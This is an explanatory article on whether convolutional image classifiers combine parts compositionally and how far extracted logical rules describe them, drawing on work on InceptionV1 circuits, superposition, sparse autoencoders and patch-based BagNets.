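# Compositional behaviour in convolutional networks and how far logical rules describe it

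## Convolutional networks, compositional structure and rules

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mostly for images. It takes a grid of pixel values, passes it through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "car", "dog" or "street". The steps in between are learned rather than written by hand. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the scores match the labels on a collection of example images.

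Researchers often describe the middle layers of convolutional networks as combining simple features into more complex ones, so that edges make up curves, curves make up wheels, and wheels and windows make up cars. If that is right, rules such as "if there are wheels and windows, there is a car" might describe the network's behaviour. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for extracting rules from trained networks to 1988. It reviews 89 papers, and most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

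### What a convolutional layer computes

A filter is a small block of weights. For example, a filter with three rows and three columns might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. To apply it to a three-by-three patch of a grey-scale picture, the network multiplies each weight by the matching pixel and adds up the nine products. A patch that runs from black (0) on the left to white (1) on the right gives 3, an evenly grey patch gives 0, and a patch that runs from white to black gives −3. This filter measures how much the picture brightens from left to right at that spot.

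A convolutional layer repeats this sum, with the same weights, at every position of its input. The results form a grid called the activation map. A filter and its map together form a unit. Many papers call a unit a "neuron" or "channel" and a filter a "kernel", but Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, use "neuron" for a single position in a map. In one of their networks, which classifies small pictures of clothing, each first-layer map has 28 × 28 = 784 positions, each with its own five-by-five patch of the picture.

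The layer then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function to the sum, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The −3 above becomes 0, so the map records brightening and discards darkening. Most layers also add a constant, called the bias, to each sum before applying ReLU. With a bias of −2, only patches that score above 2 produce a nonzero output, so a negative bias acts as a threshold. Without ReLU or a similar function, adding layers would not let the network compute anything new, because two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one.

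Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small block, often two by two, with its largest or average value. This loses some precision about where a feature was, but it lets each position in the next layer cover a larger area of the picture.

A filter in a later layer spans all the feature maps of the previous layer, with a separate weight for each map at each offset. For example, it might have positive weights on a window-detecting map in its top rows and on a wheel-detecting map in its bottom rows. Its weighted sum will then be highest where windows sit above wheels, so the weights can encode the arrangement of parts as well as a list of them.

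### Three claims under one word

Every layered network is a composition of functions. Three layers compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) whatever their weights, even if the network has random weights and recognises nothing, or has memorised its training pictures one by one. Arguments about whether networks are compositional must therefore be about what the intermediate results are, or what the network can do with them. People use the word "compositional" for at least three different claims.

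A network has part-whole structure if it computes its detector of a whole from detectors of the parts in a particular arrangement. The window-above-wheel filter is an example. Evidence for this structure has to come from inside the network, chiefly from its weights.

A network generalises compositionally if it responds correctly to new combinations of familiar parts or attributes. For example, a network trained on red circles, red squares and blue squares generalises this way if it correctly names both the colour and the shape of a blue circle. This definition concerns only the network's behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it.

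A network has subroutine structure if separate components carry out separate steps of a task. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, call this structural compositionality. In one of their tasks, a network has to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of them, one shape lies inside another and touches it; in the fourth, one of those conditions fails. The network could test for "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the answers, or it could match each image against a stored template of the two conditions together. If it tests them separately, some part of the network should handle "inside" alone, and deleting that part should hurt "inside" and largely spare "contact". If it uses a template, a deletion should hurt both about equally.

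None of the three guarantees the others. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a probabilistic model that represents shape and colour explicitly and separately, but has a strong prior for red and a weak one for blue. It may label a blue circle a red circle, so a model can fail to generalise even though it has separate components. Most earlier work tested generalisation and got mostly negative results, but such failures could come from either a network with separate components or one that matches templates.

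Generalisation without separate components is possible too, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to build a case. Let c be 1 for blue and 0 for red, and let s be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. Two hidden units compute

h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s + 1.

The output layer recovers the colour as (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2 and the shape as (h₁ − h₂ + 1)/2. Both are correct for all four combinations, including any left out of training. Yet each hidden unit mixes colour with shape, and deleting either unit damages both answers. The example also has no part-whole structure, since blueness isn't a part of a circle.

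Conversely, the car filter has part-whole structure but no component that checks the arrangement alone, because it checks for the parts and their places in a single weighted sum. The filter also does not guarantee correct answers on new combinations. If a network trained on pictures of cars and ordinary houses is given a picture of a house on a trailer, the car unit may well pass its threshold because the picture has windows above wheels.

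### The argument about constituents

The terms of this debate come from the philosophy of mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against networks of simple connected units as a theory of thinking. Their main premise was systematicity, the observation that mental abilities come in related groups. A traveller with a phrase book can learn one sentence without knowing how to produce similar ones, but no native speaker can say that John loves the girl without also being able to say that the girl loves John. They made the same point about perception, where it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

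They explained this by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, and that each part contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs, which they called the principle of compositionality. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, though such a network might implement a mind at a lower level.

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, replied that a representation can have parts in two ways. In concatenative compositionality the whole literally contains its parts, as the written formula "P&Q" contains a "P". Functional compositionality asks for less: there must be a general and reliable procedure for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. His example is a scheme that codes logical formulas as numbers. If "not" has the code 3 and P has the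 code 5, then "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by factorising, but neither digit appears in "1944". He thought networks could represent structure in this second way, and conceded that the work of showing that they could *use* it had barely begun.

The two hidden units above are a small example of functional compositionality. Together they encode colour and shape so that both can be recovered, but neither unit stands for either property. This is a problem for rules of the form "if unit 12 is active and unit 30 is active, then …", which need each constituent to have its own unit. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) build logical rules from a convolutional network by assuming that each filter corresponds to one concept, though they acknowledge that the real relation may be many-to-many.

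### One unit written as a rule

Where the assumption holds, turning a unit into a rule is simple. For example, a car unit might have inputs for wheels, windows and body, with weights 2, 2 and 1. The image classifier InceptionV1 has a real car unit with similar inputs. Each input is 1 if the part is present and 0 if absent. Ignoring positions for now, the unit is active when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

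| Parts present | Sum | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | off | off | off |
| Body only | 1 | off | off | off |
| Wheels only, or windows only | 2 | off | off | on |
| Body and one of the other two | 3 | off | on | on |
| Wheels and windows | 4 | on | on | on |
| All three | 5 | on | on | on |

At threshold 3.5 the unit computes "wheels AND windows", and the body makes no difference. At 1.5 it computes "wheels OR windows". At 2.5 it activates when at least two of the three parts are present. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a list of a unit's strongest inputs isn't enough to determine which logical function it computes.

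A literal is a condition in such a rule or its negation, such as "wheels is active" or "wheels is not active". Negative weights produce negated literals. If a fourth input, fur, is added with weight −2 and the threshold stays at 3.5, the sum can reach at most 5 − 2 = 3 when fur is present, so the unit now computes "wheels AND windows AND NOT fur".

The any-two-of-three case is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N literals are true. Towell and Shavlik (1993) discuss this form in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The standard method of the time searched each unit for sets of incoming weights large enough to pass the threshold whatever the other inputs did. On the car unit at threshold 2.5, it would return three rules, one for each pair of parts, and a reader would have to notice that together they are equivalent to a single 2-of-3 rule. Towell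 and Shavlik therefore searched for M-of-N rules directly. This form still covers a plain AND (M = N) and a plain OR (M = 1), and it can be much shorter than listing the conjunctions. For example, a 5-of-10 rule written out in full takes 252 conjunctions. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure a rule's complexity by the length of that expansion.

M-of-N rules also suit networks because, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out, each rule is itself a simple unit with equal weights and a threshold of M. But some units don't fit this form. If the car unit's weights were changed to 3 for wheels and 1 each for windows and body, and its threshold to 3.5, it would compute "wheels, and at least one of windows and body", which no single M-of-N rule over the three parts can express.

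The number of possible sets of inputs to search for rules doubles with each extra input, and a three-by-three filter that spans 256 maps has 2,304 incoming weights. Towell and Shavlik reduced the search by sorting a unit's weights into groups of similar size and replacing each weight with its group's average. They then removed groups that didn't affect whether the unit was active, retrained the biases to compensate, and wrote a rule from the remaining groups.

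A logic program is a set of if-then rules that one evaluates together, and in which whatever no rule proves counts as false. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, give a small one:

- A if B and C
- B if C and E and not D
- D if E

Suppose C and E are true. The third rule proves D from E, and the second rule fails when D is true, so B does not follow, and neither does A. Applying the second rule alone would wrongly give B, and then A, because D is not among the given facts. These rules can never prove B, since B needs E and E always makes D true. One can set a network's weights so that its units carry out a program like this exactly. Recovering a program from a trained network is much harder, in large part because trained units are rarely just on or off.

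### What a cut-off throws away

If the car unit receives graded inputs of 0.8 for wheels, 0.8 for windows and 0 for body, the sum is 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2, which is below the threshold of 3.5, so the unit is inactive. Applying the rule "wheels AND windows" requires first converting the graded inputs to true or false, a step known as binarisation. With a cutoff of 0.5, both parts count as present, so the rule is true even though the unit is inactive. The opposite error also occurs. With wheels at 1, windows at 0.4 and body at 1, the sum is 2 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.8 and the unit is active, but windows falls below the cutoff, so the rule is false. The unit reaches its threshold only because of the body input, which the rule omits as irrelevant.

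Towell and Shavlik expected errors in both directions and attributed them mostly to the combined effect of small weights that the rules omit. They limited these errors by assuming that every unit's activation is close to 0 or close to 1. That was reasonable for their networks, which used the logistic function. It maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1 and can be made steep enough to be nearly a step. ReLU, by contrast, has no upper limit. At threshold 3.5, the car unit outputs 0.5 when wheels and windows are present and 1.5 when the body is present too. A later unit may respond quite differently to those two values, but the binary version represents both as "true".

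In a convolutional network, a unit's activation is a whole map, so binarisation must also reduce that map to a single value. Townsend and colleagues add up the absolute values across the map and count the unit as active if the total exceeds that filter's average over the training pictures. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use the single position in the map whose best cut-off is most informative about the label the network gives, and apply that cut-off. The total over a map is the same wherever the activity lies, so a rule made of such totals can express "wheels AND windows" but not "windows above wheels". It therefore omits the arrangement that part-whole structure requires. Such a rule may still predict the network's output very well on ordinary photographs, because wheels are usually below windows in them.

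### Extracting rules and checking them

Rule extraction derives explicit rules from a trained network, and these rules can run in place of some part of it. Because the rules can be run, one can measure their accuracy, which is how often they give the correct label, and their fidelity, which is how often they give the same output as the network, right or wrong. Suppose a network sorts 100 pictures into two classes and gets 80 right, and a set of rules agrees with it on 90. Exactly one of them is right on each of the ten disagreements, so the rules' accuracy is between 70 and 90 per cent. Rules with 90 per cent accuracy would classify better than the network, but they would misdescribe it on all ten of the pictures that they get right and it gets wrong.

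High fidelity can also be uninformative, as the car unit shows. On inputs of 0 and 1, "wheels AND windows" matches the unit at threshold 3.5 perfectly. If the three inputs instead vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the unit is active about 13.5 per cent of the time. With cuts at 0.5, the rule agrees with the unit 86.5 per cent of the time, the same as the empty rule "never active". "Wheels AND windows" is also wrong in half of the cases in which it gives "car". Moving the cuts to 0.75 raises its fidelity to about 92 per cent without changing the rule or the unit. Reports of fidelity should therefore also state how often the output in question occurs and how the cuts were chosen.

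*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the usual classification of rule-extraction methods, based on how far into the network they go. Decompositional methods extract rules for individual units or layers and then chain them together. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that connect its inputs to its outputs. For example, TREPAN, described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries a network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

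This difference matters a lot for the question of compositional structure. If two networks have identical outputs, but one combines parts and the other matches templates, a pedagogical method would receive the same data from both and return the same rules. Only a method that examines the network's internals can tell them apart. The word "decompositional" is itself used in two ways. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use it for methods that work from the network's weights. Townsend and colleagues use it for methods that write separate rules for separate parts, and describe their own system as mostly decompositional, although it works from recorded activations and doesn't use the filters' weights. Rules of that kind record which units tend to be active together across layers, which might differ from how the weights connect them.

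Explanations can also be global, covering the network's behaviour on all inputs, or local, covering a single decision. With the threshold at 1.5, a local explanation of one picture might be "car, because of the windows". That would be true of the picture, but it would not show that wheels alone would also have been enough.

Unlike rule extraction, descriptive analysis identifies what units respond to and how they connect, without producing a substitute that can run. "This unit responds to cars, and its strongest inputs are wheels and windows" is a descriptive finding. It is true of the car unit at all three thresholds, so it cannot predict how the unit will respond to a picture of wheels alone. An extracted rule does predict this, but readers can't interpret "unit 12 AND unit 30" without knowing what those units respond to. Townsend and colleagues had to work that out by hand, by looking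 at the training pictures that activated each filter most strongly and choosing a word for them.

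## How InceptionV1 builds curves, dog heads and cars from parts

Much of what researchers know about circuits in convolutional networks comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its categories include about a hundred kinds of dog. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes thousands of hours of work on InceptionV1's individual units and the weights between them. The paper presents three claims as speculative: people can understand a network's features, people can understand the circuits that connect those features, and different networks form similar features and circuits.

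Reading a circuit means working out what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, then looking at the weights between them. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Where a weight is negative, activity in the earlier unit inhibits the later one by lowering its sum.

### Large curves from small ones

Layer mixed3b, early in the network, has ten units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their main inputs are line units and cruder curve units in the previous layer, mixed3a.

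A cruder curve unit connects to a mixed3b curve unit of the same orientation through a five-by-five grid of weights. The large positive weights form an arc, surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. The mixed3b unit's sum is therefore highest when short curves lie all along the arc and follow its direction at each point. Olah and colleagues call these tangent curves. The weights from a cruder unit of the opposite orientation are negative along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the sum at every point. When the two units' orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are larger on the side of the arc where the orientations match better.

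A simplified version fits the M-of-N form. Suppose the arc has five positions, with weight 1 for a matching short curve and −1 for an opposing one, and the threshold is 3.5. A complete arc sums to 5 and an arc with one gap sums to 4, so both activate the unit. If an opposing curve fills the gap, the sum falls to 3 and the unit is inactive. Without opposing curves, this is a 4-of-5 rule. Each literal specifies both a feature and its position, such as "short curve at the top of the arc", so the rule preserves the spatial arrangement, which a total over the whole map would lose.

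The ten units have roughly the same weights, rotated to match each unit's orientation. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. An explanation of one unit therefore applies to the other nine with small changes.

The grids in *Zoom In* simplify how InceptionV1 computes many of these connections. The network first uses a one-by-one filter bank to compress the previous layer into fewer maps, then applies three-by-three or five-by-five filters to those maps. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between the steps. When a compressed value is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, but the multiplied weights still include its contribution.

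### Seven arguments about the curve units

A unit that responds to curves in photographs might be responding to something that tends to appear with them, such as the shading on round objects. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that the mixed3b units detect curves. The first four rely on activations and the last three on weights.

| Evidence | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
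| Images that a program optimises to activate the unit | They contain curves | The unit responds to something that only accompanies curves |
| ImageNet photographs that activate the unit | Strong activations go with curves at the expected orientation, moderate ones with flawed or tilted curves | A common second stimulus that also activates the unit strongly |
| Artificial curves with varied orientation, curvature and background | The unit is active only near its orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | A detector of lines or corners, or of one kind of background |
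| Photographs that the researchers rotate gradually | As one unit's activation fades, the next unit's rises | A set of unrelated units that each respond to some curves |
| Incoming weights | They amount to a method for detecting curves | A second cause of activation, unless it lies in the many small weights |
| Outgoing weights | Later units for circles, spirals and 3D curvature use the curve units as expected | The network uses the units for something other than curves |
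| A circuit with weights set by hand | It behaves much like the original | An explanation that omits something essential |

The arguments make up for one another's weaknesses. Photographs show how a unit behaves on the pictures it normally gets, but they can't separate curves from whatever usually surrounds them. Artificial curves can, because the researcher changes one property at a time, but they cover only the alternatives that somebody thought to draw. Optimised images don't depend on anyone guessing what to draw, but other researchers doubt how much they reveal about ordinary activations, a dispute that a later section covers.

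Olah and colleagues conclude that curves activate InceptionV1's curve detectors, and that any other stimuli that do so are rare or produce weaker activations. This gives good support to the rule "if there is a curve at this orientation, the unit is active". The converse, "if the unit is active, there is a curve", is safest when only high activations count as active, because other stimuli may activate the unit weakly.

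### A curve circuit written by hand

The seventh argument is the closest this descriptive work comes to an executable rule. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) presents an artificial network that reimplements the curve units from scratch. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes this reimplementation as a small Python program that filled in the weights of a network for hundreds of units across five layers.

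The design, as Rohin Shah summarises it in the Alignment Newsletter, starts from Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at one orientation. These combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and small curves, which in turn combine into the final curves. At each step, a unit has positive weights along the tangents of the shape it detects. The network has around 50,000 parameters, but Shah estimates that equivariance cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, because many units are rotated copies of one another. He also reports that one author chose the weights without looking at the original network.

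Cammarata and colleagues compared the two versions by giving both the same artificial curves. They found that the artificial units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but gave no single figure for how closely they match. Shah notes that the artificial version, unlike the original, is not robust to colours and textures.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical account of such methods, takes the resemblance as evidence that the researchers had correctly identified how this part of InceptionV1 works. That seems mostly right, but the comparison alone can't establish it, because two networks can respond alike to artificial curves for different reasons. The link to InceptionV1 comes from the fifth argument, that the handwritten method is also visible in the trained weights. The comparison shows that this method is enough to produce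 most of the behaviour on simple drawings. Its trouble with colour and texture suggests that some of the weights it leaves out matter on photographs.

The artificial circuit has some advantages over the extracted rules of the last section, because it keeps positions and uses graded activations instead of binarised ones. However, it ends at curves, several layers before any label, so the comparison doesn't test fidelity. That would require replacing the natural units in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and counting how often the label changes.

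### Dog heads that face left or right

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each pathway inhibits the other at every step. The circuit ends in units that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

They describe the circuit as having some XOR-like properties. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A small model shows where the resemblance comes from. Let L and R be 1 when there is evidence for a left-facing or a right-facing head, and let w be the strength of the inhibition:

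left = ReLU(L − wR), right = ReLU(R − wL), head = left + right.

| L | R | Head, w = 0 | Head, w = 0.5 | Head, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model computes XOR with full inhibition and ordinary OR with half inhibition. "XOR-like" therefore describes the sign of the weights, but the logical function depends on their size. The inhibition is also local because each filter covers only a small area, so detections of two dogs in different corners of a photograph need not cancel each other out.

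XOR matters for rule extraction because no single threshold unit can compute it from L and R, and so no single M-of-N rule can either. Computing it takes an intermediate step, such as "left if L and not R" and "right if R and not L", followed by "head if left or right". A single rule from the early evidence to the final unit would have to include both cases, while rules for each layer can follow the network's steps.

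The positions of the parts matter in this circuit. A unit for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side. At the final step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the unit in regions that extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts can converge on the same point. This is part-whole structure in the strict sense, although Olah and colleagues add that eyes, snouts and other parts also reach the later head units through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right cases. The network could have recognised heads facing either direction more simply, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some classifiers do seem to ignore arrangement in this way, as the next section describes.

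Olah's talk reports that when researchers removed the unit for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that face right. The unit evidently does something that the more direct pathways can't replace. To show that the network handles the two directions separately, researchers would also need to find that the same deletion has little effect on how it classifies animals that face left.

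### A car, then a car spread over dogs

The three strongest inputs to the car unit in layer mixed4c are units for wheels, windows and car bodies in the previous layer, mixed4b. The car unit has positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom, like the window-above-wheel filter in the last section.

In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of forming another unit for cars alone. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they suspect that it frees units for other purposes. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

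Suppose four units each respond to one kind of dog, with activation 1, and a car adds 0.5 to all four. A later unit can detect the car with a weight of 0.5 on each. A car then gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and a single dog gives 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. Two different kinds of dog at the same place also give 1, so the later unit responds as it would to a car. Spreading the car over more units reduces the problem. With 100 dog units and weights and activations of 0.1, a car still gives 1 but a single dog gives only 0.1. In general, n units allow only n directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, so a network can represent many more features than it has units if it still works with a little interference between them.

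A rule with one symbol per unit goes wrong here whatever the cut-off. Suppose the symbols for the four dog units are dog A to dog D. With a cut-off of 0.75, a car makes none of them true, so the rules leave out the car even though later layers use it. With a cut-off of 0.25, a car makes all four true, so "dog A" means "dog A or a car". The rule "if dog A, dog B, dog C and dog D, then car" would work on most photographs, but anyone who read its symbols literally would think that the network recognises cars by finding four dogs. The rule-extraction method of Townsend and colleagues cannot avoid this problem because it gives each filter one concept.

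Polysemantic units create a related difficulty. The unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these have something in common, such as a shape, but optimised images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate features. The final dog-head unit also responds to several cases, but they are all dog heads, so one term covers them.

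One could label unit 4e:55 with the logical formula "cat face or car front or cat leg", but connections between such units are hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them has a single weight for 25 possible relations between meanings, so the weight doesn't show which of those relations the network uses.

### The connections that the diagrams omit

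The diagrams of these circuits contain only the strongest connections. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* shows each unit with the units in the previous layer that have the largest weights to it. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the curve units also have a long tail of smaller connections, many of which they don't understand.

Many small weights can together change the rule a unit computes, even when its three largest weights stay the same. At threshold 3.5, the car unit from the last section computes "wheels AND windows". If it had 200 more inputs with a weight of 0.02 each, and half of them were active at 1, they would add 2 to the sum. Wheels alone, with their weight of 2, would then bring the sum to 4 and pass the threshold, so the unit would no longer need windows to fire.

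*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) questions what justifies the choice of connections in the car diagram, and how much of the car unit's original behaviour would remain if only those connections were kept. Its method removes connections automatically and measures how well the unit's activations are preserved at each level of removal. It also extends the circuits back towards the pixels, because a car diagram that starts from a wheel unit doesn't explain how the network detects wheels.

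*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) suggests that the features left out of a circuit can be decisive. It studies vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them instead of applying filters. When only the features of an extracted circuit were kept, the output was about as poor as with a random set of features of the same size, and close to the result of removing everything. Restoring the most active 3 to 4 per cent of the other features brought the output nearly back to normal, but the same additions did nothing for the random set. The circuit was therefore important but could not produce the behaviour alone, and a rule based only on its features would have left out conditions that the network needs. This result does not settle whether InceptionV1's circuits are similarly incomplete, because its architecture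 is so different.

### Finding circuits automatically

In his talk, Olah said that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units and that the group understood about 3,000 of them quite well. The group had covered around 80 per cent of the early layers but had explored the later ones, where the dog and car units are, much less. Studying the rest by hand would take a very long time.

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) start from a set of example pictures instead of a single unit. For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, they multiply the size of the earlier unit's activation by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would alter the later unit's map, and average this score over the pictures. An earlier unit with activation 4 and gradient 0.5 scores 2, while one with activation 10 and gradient 0 scores 0. They then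 pick a fixed number of units in each layer, choosing those with the highest total scores to the units picked in neighbouring layers, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

On 100 photographs of cars, with five units per layer, it recovered all four units of the hand-drawn car circuit, including the three inputs in mixed4b. It also found other car units in each of the three layers it covered. The original diagram was correct but incomplete, because the network has more than one unit for cars and more than three inputs that matter.

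Rajaram and colleagues also built CatFish, a dataset whose parts they knew in advance. Each picture places images from two ImageNet classes on a neutral background, and its label is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". The dataset has 20 such labels, made from 10 classes. The researchers trained InceptionV1 further on these pictures and looked for a circuit for each concept, using pictures that show the same concept twice. They then cut the connections between a circuit's first two layers and left the rest of the network unchanged.

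Cutting the circuits that their method found greatly reduced accuracy on labels that contain the concept and slightly raised it on the other labels. Cutting the most active units instead worked less well. Cutting random units had a negligible effect, and so did cutting units chosen by the size of their weights. Olah and colleagues had used weight size to find the inputs to the car unit. A large weight has no effect if the earlier unit is inactive on the pictures being tested, so a diagram of the largest weights can omit what drives the output.

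The errors are more informative than the loss of accuracy. After the researchers cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to all the labels that contain "loafer", so it had lost the sports-car concept but kept the loafer one. The circuits for pairs also shared many units with the circuits for their two concepts. Lepori and colleagues look for this kind of result when they delete a component to test for subroutine structure, and it makes "tabby AND pajama" a fair description of what the network computes. It provides no evidence about arrangement, because a CatFish label depends only on which two things are in the picture.

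Rajaram and colleagues then used the method on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Misleading words in a picture can easily fool CLIP. They removed a circuit for text from one layer, cutting 6 per cent of that layer's connections. Accuracy on traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them rose from 3 to 87 per cent.

Some pairs of concepts are harder to separate. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, reports that circuits for different categories shared from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent of their connections. Where two circuits overlap almost completely, deleting one would also delete almost all of the other, so there would be little basis in the network for treating them as separate conditions in a rule.

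### New symbols from sparse autoencoders

Automatic discovery in this form still selects whole units, so superposition remains a problem for it. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, takes a different approach and replaces the units with a longer list of features. Her tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to describe the activations of a layer as a sum of a few directions:

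x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of all unit activations at one position in the image, b is a constant, each d is a direction across the units, and each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalizes the sum of the f values, which keeps most of them at zero.

The four dog units show why a penalty of this kind can undo superposition. Suppose the autoencoder has one direction for each kind of dog and a fifth for the car, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A picture of a car produces those activations. The autoencoder could describe them as 0.5 of each dog direction, for a total of 4 × 0.5 = 2, or as 1 of the car direction, for a total of 1, so the penalty favours the car direction.

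Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, up to mixed3b, with two to eight times as many features as units. In mixed3b she found features that match the known curve units, and others that respond to curves at orientations where no unit does. The curve units therefore leave gaps in the range of orientations, although *Zoom In* describes them as covering the full range. A rule with one symbol per unit would have no symbol for curves at the missing orientations.

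She also found that some puzzling units split into simpler features. One second-layer unit that earlier researchers could not categorise contributed to features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Another, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a boundary feature specific to fur.

A third case involves InceptionV1 units that respond to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split one of these units into two single-curve features and another that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that this double feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a stronger penalty. The double feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the features an autoencoder finds evidently depend on a setting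 the researcher chooses, and so would any rules that used those features as symbols.

Gorton calls her paper a very early report. She presents examples but does not systematically count how many units split cleanly. The five layers she studied also come before the layer where the car feature spreads over dog units, so her results do not cover the best-known case of superposition in InceptionV1.

### The same circuits in other networks

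Olah and colleagues suspect that networks converge on similar features. If each network instead built its curves and cars in its own way, rules from InceptionV1 would reveal little about any other network. The researchers found curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, all convolutional classifiers. In the same networks, they found units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which help to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet.

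They call this evidence anecdotal. Finding similar activations in two networks is not enough, because a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would be active on many of the same pictures. One would have to find the same features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Olah also mentions that some networks that learned to play Atari games may be an exception, since they seem largely not to form features that people can name.

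Later work has produced one comparison closer to that standard, from outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a curve feature in a vision transformer back through its layers. Colour-contrast features combine into a line, lines combine into a curve, and curves and lines combine into a more complex curve. The order closely resembles the one in InceptionV1, even though a transformer has no filters that slide across the picture. However, this is a single case study of curves, and dog heads and cars would be a harder test because curves are the features most likely to be common to all vision networks.

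*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) studies how networks join separate local edges into one longer outline, called contour integration, by changing the architecture. The researchers got AlexNet to do this in a way that resembles human vision. According to the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, this required two things, one of which was a gradual increase, from layer to layer, in the area that each unit covers. The researchers also built "pinhole" versions, whose units covered only small areas until a few final layers took in the whole picture at once. These versions had access to the same picture but performed much worse, which suggests that assembling shapes in small steps, as the curve circuit does, helps with the task itself.

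## How classifiers respond to scrambled images and new combinations

The weights of InceptionV1's car unit are arranged to detect windows above wheels, but a network with such a unit might still output "car" when the parts are in the wrong places. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network by rearranging the parts of a picture and checking whether the label changes. They can also test whether the network generalises compositionally by showing it a shape in a colour never paired with that shape in the training pictures.

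### Classifying pictures from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built convolutional networks that cannot use the arrangement of large parts. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, in which one-by-one filters replace many of the three-by-three filters. One-by-one filters do not combine neighbouring positions, so each unit in the last convolutional layer covers only a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. Even the largest square covers about 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture.

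A BagNet gives each patch a score for every label, then averages the scores across the picture. The average is the same wherever the patches lie, so the network cannot detect whether a saddle is above the wheels. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Arrangement still matters inside a patch, so a BagNet could recognise the layout of an object only 30 pixels wide.

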